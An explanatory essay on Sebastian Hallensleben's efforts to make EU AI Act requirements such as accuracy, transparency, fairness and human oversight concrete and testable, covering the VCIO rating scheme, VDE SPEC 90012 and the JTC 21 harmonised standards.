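# Sebastian Hallensleben on making AI trustworthiness requirements concrete and testable

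## The gap between legal requirements and engineering practice

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024 and amended in July 2026. Its most detailed requirements apply to AI systems used for purposes it lists as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting job applications, scoring exams and credit scoring. Article 15 requires the makers of these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

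Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which an engineer cannot test for as written. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 job applications, 50 of them from suitable people. A program that rejects everybody is right 950 times, so it is 95% accurate but useless. Another program finds 45 of the 50 suitable people but also accepts 100 unsuitable ones. It makes 105 mistakes, so it is only 89.5% accurate, but most employers would much prefer it. Before anyone can judge whether either program is accurate enough, somebody has to decide what to count, which test data to use and what score is needed to pass, and Article 15 doesn't specify any of these.

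Sebastian Hallensleben has worked on that problem since 2019. According to the OECD's *Sebastian Hallensleben* profile, he trained as a physicist, started out in IT for the financial and telecoms sectors, and later headed digitalisation and AI at VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies. He now chairs JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that writes AI standards. He also co-chairs the OECD's work on AI risk and accountability and is Chief Trust Officer of Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. Informa Connect's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, a speaker profile for a Brussels forum in September 2026, lists all three posts as current.

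Hallensleben has consistently argued that terms like transparency, fairness and robustness are of little use until they are defined as properties that others can check. He has tried to do this, often with collaborators, first through a rating scheme for AI ethics, then through the European standards for the AI Act, and most recently through quality indices tied to automated tests.

### What the Act asks for, and where it stops

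The Act gives some guidance on accuracy. Recital 74, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a CV sorter and a surgical robot need not meet the same level. The recital doesn't set a numerical threshold. Article 15 requires the European Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It also requires the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name) to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The maker of the reject-everybody program could truthfully declare 95%, and the article contains no method for deciding whether 95% on that metric is appropriate.

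The gap is wider for robustness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Taken literally, "as possible" sets no limit, since engineers can nearly always add another backup. The article doesn't list faults to test or set a tolerable failure rate. Its cybersecurity paragraph is more useful to an engineer because it names attacks that a tester can stage, such as poisoning the training data or feeding in inputs designed to make the model err, but it doesn't specify how many of these attacks a system must withstand.

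*Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for developers from the aai-institute, warns that the Act does not clearly define these terms, then matches common engineering practices to the paragraphs of Article 15. One such practice is containerisation, or packaging software so that it runs in the same environment everywhere. This plausibly helps with the duty to perform consistently, but it does not affect how often the system is right.

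The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what a system's instructions for use must contain, including the provider's contact details, the intended purpose, the tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and the hardware the system needs. An inspector can easily check these items, although several apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", among them the system's performance for particular groups of people. The general duty behind the list is harder to check. The system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use the system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A recruiter and a data scientist need different explanations. One could show recruiters fifty outputs and count how many they misread, but the Act prescribes no such test and sets no acceptable number of misreadings.

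The requirement for human oversight is also hard to test. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system while it is in use, with measures in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, halt it with a stop button or something similar, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A tester can easily check that a stop button exists, but finding out whether a tired clerk who approves hundreds of recommendations a day would ever press it takes an experiment, and nobody has specified which one. The article's one numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely by their biometric features. This rule has an exception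 for police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate.

The main provision on bias is the European Commission's *Article 10*, which deals with data. Providers must examine their data sets for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative". Adding a threshold would not make these requirements testable, because reasonable ways of measuring bias can conflict. Say 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A program that makes no errors selects those 40 men and 20 women, so it selects men at twice the rate. To equalise the rates, it would have to turn down qualified men or accept unqualified women. (The judgement of who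 is qualified may also be biased.) Some people would call equal error rates fair and others equal selection rates, and Article 10 does not specify which should apply.

The 2026 amendments made it easier for more organisations to measure bias lawfully, but left them to decide what to measure. Measuring bias often requires sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems.

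The EU AI Act uses open terms because one text has to cover both exam marking and robot-assisted surgery, and any figure that suited one would be absurd for the other. Some legal scholars try to narrow these terms using legal principles. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes a framework based on proportionality, under which controls should match the risk. That may help a provider or a judge rule out extremes, but it is hard to see how it would produce a test procedure.

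### Objectives in the law, detail in the standards

In *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, a talk he gave in Nicosia in January 2026, Hallensleben described the Act's high-risk rules as "broad requirements only", with the details still to come from other documents. In his account, the law sets objectives and high-level requirements, and technical standards provide a formally recognised way to implement them.

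The EU has regulated products this way for decades. Since 1985, as the European Ombudsman recounts, EU legislation of this type has set only "essential requirements" and left technical details to standards. According to a slide that Hallensleben (2025) credits to the Commission in *The Role of European Standardization for AI*, essential requirements define the results to attain or the hazards to deal with, and do not specify technical solutions. For example, the law can require that workers cannot reach a machine's moving parts, and a standard can give the safe distance in millimetres.

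It is less clear whether the division carries over to AI. The length of a human arm is a matter of fact, but whoever writes equal error rates or equal selection rates into a standard decides something that the legislators left open. Hallensleben recognises part of this danger. In his May 2025 slides he called on standard-writers to respect the outcome of political processes, and in *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* (September 2025) he listed attempts to renegotiate the AI Act through standards among the risks to the work. But even a committee that fully respects Article 10 has to choose between the two measures.

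The obvious existing standard for the EU to adopt was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Hallensleben reports that the EU gave an early and clear "no", and he identifies three mismatches with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations, while the Act needs requirements on products. It defines risk as uncertainty, but the Act's approach calls for risk as harm multiplied by the probability of harm. It also collects good practice rather than setting the measurable, enforceable requirements the Act needs. An organisation could therefore manage its AI very well under ISO/IEC 42001 and have no evidence about whether its CV sorter works.

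### Harmonised standards and the proof of conformity

The standards that carry legal weight are harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the European Commission has requested and cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the procedure. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request stating which legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act it named ten areas, including data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The standards bodies write the text, and Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission then checks each published standard against the Act and cites it in the Official Journal only if it fits, with an annex that maps each legal requirement to the matching clauses.

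Once a standard is cited, the law presumes that a system complying with it meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees with this "presumption of conformity" has to prove its case. If a standard required a CV sorter to find at least nine in ten suitable applicants in a sample drawn in a specified way, for example, a provider whose program passed would no longer need to argue about what "appropriate" means.

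Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so following a standard on accuracy creates no presumption about human oversight. A standard could also be as vague as the law. If it only told providers to select an appropriate metric and justify the choice, those who followed it would still get the legal benefit. The value of the presumption therefore depends on how concrete the standards turn out to be.

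The standards are voluntary, and providers may show by other means that they comply. But Hallensleben describes the standards as the route with legal certainty, and providers have a strong incentive to use them. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, the recitals of the amending regulation cited the late arrival of the standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected.

A provider must then show that its system meets the requirements, with or without a standard. This conformity assessment has two basic routes. In the first, called internal control, the provider checks its own system. In the second, a notified body, an outside organisation officially designated for the task, assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

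The route depends mostly on the use. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education and credit scoring. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may choose either route if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. Where AI is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, the assessment follows that product's procedure. The 2026 amendments, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, add that a manufacturer does not need an outside body merely because a product's safety component is a high-risk AI system.

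In most cases, the provider assesses its own compliance. *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 17*, published by the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute on the digital society, criticises the Act for requiring external control only in very limited cases. The criticism is fair, and self-assessment makes concrete standards more important, because a provider can hardly fail when the requirement is only to be "appropriate". With a fixed test, a provider would have to falsify a result to cheat, and an authority can catch this by repeating the test.

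### Consensus, then concrete wording

In *Operationalising Trust* (2023), slides for a summer school, Hallensleben defined standardisation in two parts: building consensus among all relevant stakeholders, and formulating this consensus in a concrete, specific and practically useful way. His AI Commons profile, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, has the same definition but describes the second part more practically, as producing a result that can guide engineers in their day-to-day work. By 2026 he was telling audiences that standardisation has two deliverables, the visible documents and the invisible consensus that gives them their legitimacy.

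The definition explains why Hallensleben, a physicist at an engineering association, would see standards as a tool for ethics. There were already plenty of ethical principles for AI by then. His 2023 slides set the challenge of finding an approach that industry, regulators and citizens could all accept and that made ethics "measurable" and enforceable. That requires wording concrete enough to be more than another list of principles, and enough agreement on it that it isn't just one company's opinion.

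The same slides lay out what a standard on AI ethics might contain. It could state explicit moral rules, for instance that a child matters more than an old person when a machine cannot save both. It could instead prescribe only processes, such as an ethics board in every company. Hallensleben focused on an option between the two, a standardised description of the product with a grade for each value, such as A for privacy, D for transparency and B for fairness. He and others had developed this approach from 2019 in a rating scheme that breaks values down into observable facts. People who will never agree on whose life matters more may still agree on how to check whether a company has documented its training data. Grading the product also avoids a weakness of process rules, which a company can satisfy by holding ethics board meetings without changing the product.

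The consensus half of the definition is the more fragile one. In *Generative AI and international standardization*, Hallensleben (2025) concedes that the inclusion on which standards base their legitimacy has limits in practice. He puts it more bluntly in his May 2025 slides, where all relevant stakeholders take part in theory, but participation in practice depends on who has the time, the technical specialists and the knowledge of the process. The Weizenbaum Institute goes further and concludes that large corporations can dominate the writing of standards. If that is right, the second half of the definition makes the problem worse, because a concrete standard fixes the interests of those who took part more firmly than a vague one would.

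Applying this approach to the AI Act raises a further difficulty. In the 2023 slides, Hallensleben separated measuring a value from deciding what level is acceptable in a given application, which he called a political decision that every jurisdiction takes differently. A grading scheme can keep the two separate by reporting "transparency D" and leaving others to decide whether D is good enough. This is harder under the Act, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify that level. If a harmonised standard on accuracy sets the level, a technical committee will have taken what Hallensleben himself regards as a political decision. If the standard instead tells providers how to set their own level, most of them will also check for themselves whether they have reached it.

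## 2019 to 2022: breaking values down into observable facts

In April 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group published *From Principles to Practice*, which presented the rating scheme that Hallensleben and others had been developing since 2019. VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group, which included computer scientists, philosophers, engineers and social scientists. Hallensleben is the paper's first author, but the core idea comes from earlier work by Christoph Hubig, a philosopher in the group.

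By then, organisations had published well over a hundred sets of guidelines for AI ethics. Nearly all of them listed the same values, such as privacy, fairness and transparency, but didn't make clear what a company should do about them. The group saw three obstacles. First, what a value requires depends on the setting. A system used in court needs more privacy and fairness than one that organises a production line. Second, much depends on the organisation that uses the system. A developer can build a CV sorter that explains its scores, but applicants learn nothing if the employer keeps the explanations to itself. Third, developers want plain instructions from an ethics framework, while buyers want to compare products and citizens want something they can understand at a glance.

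### Values, criteria, indicators, observables

The group's method, VCIO, breaks a value down over four levels. A value is a general concern, such as transparency. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates the value. One criterion for transparency is that the provider discloses where its data sets come from. People usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so each criterion has indicators, which are questions such as whether the provider has documented the data's origin. Observables are the possible answers, ordered from best to worst, in this case from complete logging of all training and operating data, with version control, to no logging.

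The group argues that people have to make and defend value judgements at every level, including when they choose what to measure, because each level does not simply follow from the one above. It borrows an example from Hubig. Everyone agrees that a lake should have good water, but low phosphate suits the people who drink from it better than those who fish there, who care about the fish's food chain. A chemist can measure the phosphate very precisely without settling whose standard should count.

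VCIO can replace a vague disagreement about whether a CV sorter is fair with several narrower ones, such as whether a provider should have to consult the people its system affects. It can also put the chosen answers in writing, where others can object to them. This is useful, but it can't prove to everyone's satisfaction that the sorter is fair, and the grade will always depend partly on who wrote the questions.

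Even so, the AI Ethics Impact Group distrusted prescribing only procedures, an alternative that Hallensleben also passed over in his slides. It warned that process rules alone invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, and leave decisions that matter to society to internal committees. The group still kept some process rules, because much of what makes a system fair happens in the organisation around it. Its indicators include questions about both the product and how a company builds and uses it.

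### A label for the product, a matrix for its use

The group proposed showing the results on a label like the EU's energy label, with a letter from A to G for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. It considered two ways of turning many observables into one letter. One was averaging, as with school marks, where a good test makes up for a bad one. The other was setting minimum requirements, as with water quality ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is. The group chose minimum requirements because it regarded every indicator as a necessary condition. For example, checking a CV sorter for bias has no effect if the company does nothing about the bias it finds. The group acknowledged that a provider held at a C by one indicator gains nothing by improving the others, and suggested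 adding a plus sign to the letter to reward such improvements.

The label describes a system without judging whether it is good enough for a particular use. A program that predicts reoffending gets the same letters whether a parole board uses it or a prison service uses it to plan support after release. To work out which letters a use should require, the group adopted a risk matrix that Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig had proposed in 2019. One axis is the intensity of potential harm, which covers fundamental rights, the number of people affected and effects on society as a whole. The other is people's dependence on the decision, which covers whether a human reviews it and whether they can switch to another system or challenge the result. The same recommendation algorithm can be low on both axes when it chooses clothing adverts and high on both when it controls access to medicines.

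The matrix has five classes. Class 0 needs no ethics rating, and the group expected most AI systems to fall into it. In class 1, outsiders must be able to analyse the system as a black box, and the operator must explain how the system fits into the wider decision process. Class 2 adds disclosure of the input data and requires quality claims that others can verify. Class 3 permits only decisions that humans can understand. Class 4 permits no AI, and the group gives autonomous weapons as its example. A regulator could then require, for example, at least a B for every value in class 2.

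The group refused to measure potential harm by multiplying the damage by its probability. It argued that this would equate going out without an umbrella before a storm with the risk of a nuclear accident. (By Hallensleben's later account, the AI Act calls for risk in just this multiplied form.)

### The 2022 specification

The group called its indicators work in progress and not detailed enough for direct use. VDE developed them into VDE SPEC 90012, published in April 2022 with Hallensleben as project lead. The specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), contains 53 indicators under five values. Environmental sustainability no longer has its own letter rating and is part of fairness.

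A VDE SPEC doesn't require all potential stakeholders to take part. Ten of the seventeen experts listed for this one came from BASF, Siemens, SAP and TÜV Süd, and the others from universities, a research institute and the think tank iRights.Lab. The list includes no consumer group or trade union, and VDE didn't publish a draft beforehand. The document had the concrete wording that Hallensleben's definition of standardisation requires, but only part of the consensus.

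The table follows four indicators from the question to three of the seven possible grades.

| Indicator | A | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (T1.1): has the provider documented the data's origin? | Structured datasheets detail who collected the data, by what method, and how they handled it | Only general information | No documentation |
| Human oversight (A3.4): can a person understand the system's state and take over quickly? | The provider designed a seamless handover and tested it across the full range of operation | The provider designed a seamless handover but did not test it | The provider neither designed nor tested for a handover |
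| Fairness (F1.5): does the provider use metrics to track fairness? | Several public metrics match the provider's definition of fairness, and affected groups helped develop them | Several metrics | No metric |
| Robustness (R2.1): can the provider's management of the system cope with changing conditions? | Continuous monitoring and testing cover all the conditions the system may meet | Occasional monitoring and testing, with integrity checks | No monitoring or testing |

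This is much more definite than the Act's wording, because an auditor can ask for the datasheets and read them. The handover indicator comes closest to a real test, though it sets no time limit for a person to regain control. The robustness grades depend on the words "continuous", "regular" and "occasional", but the SPEC gives no intervals for them, so a provider that tests its system every three months might get a C from one auditor and a D from another.

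The fairness indicator handles the conflict between equal error rates and equal selection rates sensibly. The provider chooses a definition of fairness, and gets a better grade for choosing it with the people affected and publishing it. The 2020 report's treatment of the conflict was less careful. Its best observable for bias in training data combined equal selection rates with equal odds, which means that qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group, and so do unqualified people. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are qualified. If a program selects a share *q* of the qualified people and a share *u* of the unqualified, it selects 40*q* + 60*u* men and 20*q* + 80*u* women. These numbers are equal only if *q* = *u*, so a program could earn the top grade only by selecting unqualified people as readily as qualified ones, which would make it useless.

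The 2022 version avoids this problem, but none of its grades for this indicator depend on the metrics' results. A CV sorter that rejects every woman could still get an A on this indicator if its maker measured and published this in the approved way.

### How the grades add up

Each grade has a score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. An assessor averages the scores of a criterion's indicators, rounds the result and converts it back into a letter. Indicators graded A, A and G score 0, 0 and 6, which average 2, so the criterion gets a C.

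Some indicators override the average. A negative anchor is a necessary condition, so a G on it gives the whole criterion a G. If the G in the example belongs to a negative anchor, the criterion drops from C to G. A positive anchor is a sufficient condition, so an A on it gives the whole criterion an A. For example, a provider that can justify its claim that its data set contains no personal data gets an A for protecting personal data, whatever its other grades on that criterion.

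On his slides, Hallensleben used the question about the data's origin as an example of a negative anchor, but the SPEC's tables don't label that or any other indicator as one. The strictest part of the rule therefore seems not to have applied to any indicator in the published version. Even if it had, only a G, the lowest rating, would have triggered it. An F on a negative anchor counts as an ordinary 5, so an F there and two As elsewhere average about 1.7 and give a C, while a G there and two As give a G.

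The assessor then averages the criteria to grade the value, this time without anchors. Suppose the four criteria for transparency get G, A, B and B. Their scores of 6, 0, 1 and 1 average 2, and the label shows a C. A buyer can't distinguish this system, which may have failed a necessary condition, from one that is mediocre throughout.

The result for fairness can be even stranger, because its three criteria cover fairness during development, working conditions (including those of people who label data) and ecological sustainability. A provider that gets a G for the first and an A for each of the others also averages 2. A company that did nothing to prevent discrimination can therefore get a C for fairness if it uses clean electricity and provides decent working conditions.

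Even the rounding rule is ambiguous. Hauschke and Hildebrandt tell assessors to round to "the next integer", but their example, which rounds 0.5 to 1, fits both rounding up and rounding to the nearest whole number. Grades of A, B and D average 1.33, which is a C if rounded up and a B if rounded to the nearest whole number.

The averaging seems to conflict with the 2020 report, which held that indicators are necessary conditions and that one cannot substitute for another. The conflict is only partial, because the report also allowed some observed values to compensate for each other and others to have "killer" effects, which negative anchors resemble. The SPEC doesn't explain the change. It was probably meant to address the drawback that the group had admitted in 2020, since averaging gives providers some credit for improving any indicator. But a decent letter grade no longer rules out a serious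 failure, which is probably what a buyer most wants to know about. Resaro's later quality indices do not average indicators.

### What the letters measure

Hallensleben compared the scheme to the energy labels on household appliances in an interview for *Trust in AI*, Strehlitz's (2022) article in VDE's magazine. The comparison makes the scheme sound more quantitative than it is. A fridge's grade depends on how much electricity it uses in a standard test, whereas most of the SPEC's indicators cover whether a company has documented, assessed or published something. The only percentages in the grades are for the share of renewable energy in data centres, and no indicator measures how accurate the system is. To get the best grade on development quality, a provider must justify its choice of metrics and test the system live, but the SPEC sets no minimum score.

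A system gets the top grade for explainability only if people can follow its entire reasoning, so large neural networks probably can't get it. Hallensleben told Strehlitz that "we have no idea" whether their individual decisions can be explained even in principle.

Relying on documents makes sense because the SPEC, like the Act, has to cover very different products, and an auditor can ask any maker for a datasheet. But it also brings back the "fig leaf" problem. A large compliance department can produce datasheets, impact assessments and monitoring plans for a bad product, and these would improve the product's label.

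In *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand revise the approach of the 2020 report, which Hillerbrand co-wrote. They add a level of principles between values and criteria, because values describe what is good without telling a developer what to do. They apply their version to a robot that searches for radiological hazards and to a face-swapping app, and argue that scoring should depend on how a system is used.

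In one of their invented cases, the robot detects 95% of people in general but only 50% of people of colour. They argue that this failure should carry up to the grade for justice, because a person the robot misses could die. For a face-swapping app that works less well for some skin tones, they think averaging might be acceptable. They also argue that a D can already be a failure. In another example, the robot gets a D for protection against attacks. Averaging at the higher levels still gives it a B for well-being, while carrying the failure upwards gives it a D.

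Their argument is convincing for the robot, but it undermines the 2020 design. If the use determines which grades count as failures, nobody can issue a label before knowing the use, and the label is no longer separate from the risk matrix. The example also depends on a gap in detection rates, which the SPEC doesn't grade, since none of its seven indicators for fairness in development sets a limit on it.

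*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, a second study, concerns the first task of VCIO, clarifying what a value means. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including the AI Act and VDE SPEC 90012. At least two of the researchers assessed each document, and a larger group settled their disagreements. They listed the SPEC among three documents whose definition of transparency was unclear or missing, and found that no two documents had fully compatible conceptions of it. If the SPEC's twelve indicators are taken as its definition, an A for transparency means only a good result on that list, and a buyer can't compare it with a claim made under another document. The SPEC did better on audiences, since only it and the AI Act specifically addressed transparency towards regulators and public authorities.

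### From the trust label to MISSION KI

In his 2022 slides, *How standardisation brings AI trustworthiness into practice*, Hallensleben described an AI Trust Alliance that would run the label. Companies would join it to get a licence, then either declare their own compliance or hire an approved certifier, and register the product in a public database. The self-declaration option was less strict than the group's initial idea in 2020, which was to require independent assessment for grades A to D and let manufacturers declare only grades E to G themselves.

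Strehlitz reported in July 2022 that the first version had drawn plenty of attention, though that is weak evidence that people were using it. A year later, fifteen months after publication, Hallensleben still marked the alliance that was meant to license the label as "under construction". He also suggested in his slides that many products could show conformity with the AI Act at the same time, but a VDE SPEC can't confer the presumption of conformity by itself because it is not a harmonised standard.

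VCIO has lasted longer. In November 2025, the partners in MISSION KI, a German initiative on AI and the data economy, presented a voluntary quality standard for AI systems below the Act's high-risk threshold. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), VDE developed the standard with PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. VDE's announcement doesn't mention VCIO, but the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* states that providers rate their systems "via a VCIO catalogue".

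The procedure differs from the 2020 design in ways that address some of the criticism. A provider first describes the system's use and analyses what needs protection, which determines which requirements matter most. It then rates the system on six dimensions: data governance, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and AI-specific cybersecurity. It must also document tests and other evidence, and it can access technical assessment software through an open-source tool. This allows more checking of how a system behaves than a list of questions about paperwork does.

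Companies still assess their own systems against the standard, although VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers them help with the evaluation. The AI Act imposes only transparency duties for limited-risk systems, so a provider can usually keep a poor result to itself.

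## 2021 to 2026: writing the AI Act's requirements as European standards

JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 and Hallensleben now chairs, is responsible for writing standards that can confer the presumption of conformity, which VDE SPEC 90012 could not do. In January 2026, Hallensleben counted about 200 experts from about 25 countries in the committee and more than 1,000 at national level. He called this a record size and attributed it to the range of interests and applications involved and to AI's high profile.

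JTC 21 has five working groups. One advises on strategy, and the others cover operational matters such as risk management, engineering, foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity. Hallensleben (2025) writes in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* that the national standards bodies hold the decision-making power, so the drafts are the committee's work rather than his own.

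### Documents and consensus

Hallensleben's two deliverables are the documents and the consensus behind them, and the consensus is harder to produce. A few engineers could probably write an accuracy test for CV sorters in a month. But if they all worked for companies that sell CV sorters, nobody else would have much reason to accept a test they wrote for their employers' products.

In his January 2026 talk, Hallensleben listed five "fundamental divergences" that the consensus has to bridge: between the safety and security communities, EU and non-EU companies, providers and deployers, large and small companies, and industry and civil society. The first is hard to bridge because safety engineers mostly plan for accidents, while security engineers plan for an opponent who adapts. Providers and deployers can also have conflicting interests. A provider may want to leave human oversight to its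 customers, who would rather buy a product that needs little of it. The committee's draft on human oversight devotes a clause to measures that deployers carry out, including limits on the risk that may remain.

In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission describes the checklist it uses to judge whether the standards are concrete enough. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should apply to the product's design and properties, not to the company's competence or resources. This is close to what Hallensleben has wanted since 2019. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts. They found problems with how the standards fitted together and with the "granularity" of the technical requirements, which probably means that many were too general.

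### The first finished standard

Only one of the standards, EN 18286, had legal effect by October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to design, check and monitor its systems. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October.

The quality management standard is an odd one to come first, since it applies to the company and not to the product. It applies to the company because Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 also applies to companies, but the Commission had ruled it out for this purpose.

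CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 that went out for comment, defines quality as the characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements. It explicitly excludes customer expectations, which the general quality standard ISO 9001 includes. For a CV sorter, this definition is circular because the program has quality if it complies with the Act, and the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy. The draft defines verification as confirmation through objective evidence, which can come from either document review or testing. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore gets the presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not for its program's accuracy.

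The table shows the latest known stage of the main standards. The prefix "pr" marks a draft, and the enquiry is the public consultation in which national bodies also vote. The stages come from a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), and from the catalogues of DIN, the German standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*), and iTeh Standards, a standards retailer (*Artificial Intelligence*).

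| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German edition of the draft published in August 2026 |
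| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | German project begun in August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | Sent to enquiry in March 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Accuracy of language processing | Draft published in September 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | In development in July 2026 |

### Oversight, transparency, robustness and bias

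JTC 21's projects are confidential while experts work on them, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Anyone can comment once a draft reaches the enquiry, though the text isn't necessarily free. The Greek standards body put the whole quality management draft online, but DIN charges at least €105.20 for the human oversight draft of about 30 pages.

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the human oversight draft is more specific than Article 14. The draft separates three kinds of oversight: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It has separate functional requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state. Other clauses cover the time available to react, which the handover indicator in VDE SPEC 90012 left out, and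 cases where it isn't technically possible for a person to intervene in real time.

The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which could provide the missing experiment on whether a tired clerk would ever overrule the machine. The clause takes up less than a page, and the draft's only table maps its clauses to the Act, so the clause probably requires providers to run a test without specifying how many clerks to include, how many errors to plant or what share the clerks must catch.

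The committee has made less visible progress on transparency. VDE already refers companies to the draft standard, prEN 18229-2, for best practices, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it only as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors. It is unclear from this whether the standard will require a test of how well recruiters understand a program's output.

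None of the four current parts of prEN 18229 has robustness in its title, and neither does any of the major JTC 21 projects in the July 2026 data sheet. In an earlier list from Portail Qualité, prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness, but that number is now used for transparency. An international series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers the robustness of neural networks, but it doesn't confer the presumption of conformity.

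The full title of prEN 18283, the draft standard on bias, includes "concepts, measures and requirements". The most important question is whether it specifies equal error rates or equal selection rates, or leaves the choice to the provider. The risk management draft suggests that the choice will be left to the provider, because it discusses how to set acceptable levels of interference with fundamental rights only in an informative annex, which gives guidance and sets no requirements.

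### Accuracy, from the Act to the audit

The only public text on prEN 18229-4, the new part on accuracy, is a brief description of its scope in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Until that part is published, the closest thing to a procedure for the CV sorter is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228.

The provider starts with the program's intended purpose, such as sorting applications for nursing jobs, and its foreseeable misuse, such as sorting applications for management jobs. It then identifies hazards, such as the program missing a suitable nurse, who loses the chance of a job. The provider estimates how likely this is and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk. It might decide that the program may miss at most one in ten suitable applicants. It writes a test plan, runs the tests and reports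 the results. If the program misses too many, the provider changes it or adds a safeguard, such as a person who rereads rejected applications, and then evaluates the remaining risk.

According to its scope, the draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the provider sets them. JTC 21 has thus avoided the decision that Hallensleben calls political by leaving it to the company that sells the product, rather than to a parliament or a regulator. That seems worse than having the committee decide.

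An auditor inspecting the risk management file should be able to see whether the provider set its criteria, the test followed the plan and the result met the criteria. This improves on Article 15, because the maker of the program that rejects everybody would have to write down that missing every suitable applicant is acceptable. A provider that accepts missing four in ten suitable applicants is harder to object to. The draft requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so an authority could point to competitors that miss only one in ten, if it knows of any. However, for most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, no outside auditor checks the file before the product goes on sale.

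The more specialised standards specify more of how to measure. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the computer vision standard prEN 18281 gives guidance on selecting evaluation methods and sets requirements for implementing the metrics. A provider can still choose a metric that favours its system but has to calculate it in the prescribed way. This makes results easier to reproduce and, when providers choose the same metric, easier to compare.

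### Whether the tests would be statistically valid

Bernhard Nessler, Thomas Doms and Sepp Hochreiter had criticised this approach in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), when the Act was still a draft. They argued that a conformity assessment needs a precise definition of the domain in which the system will work, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and tests on independent random samples from that domain, which cannot be drawn unless the domain is defined.

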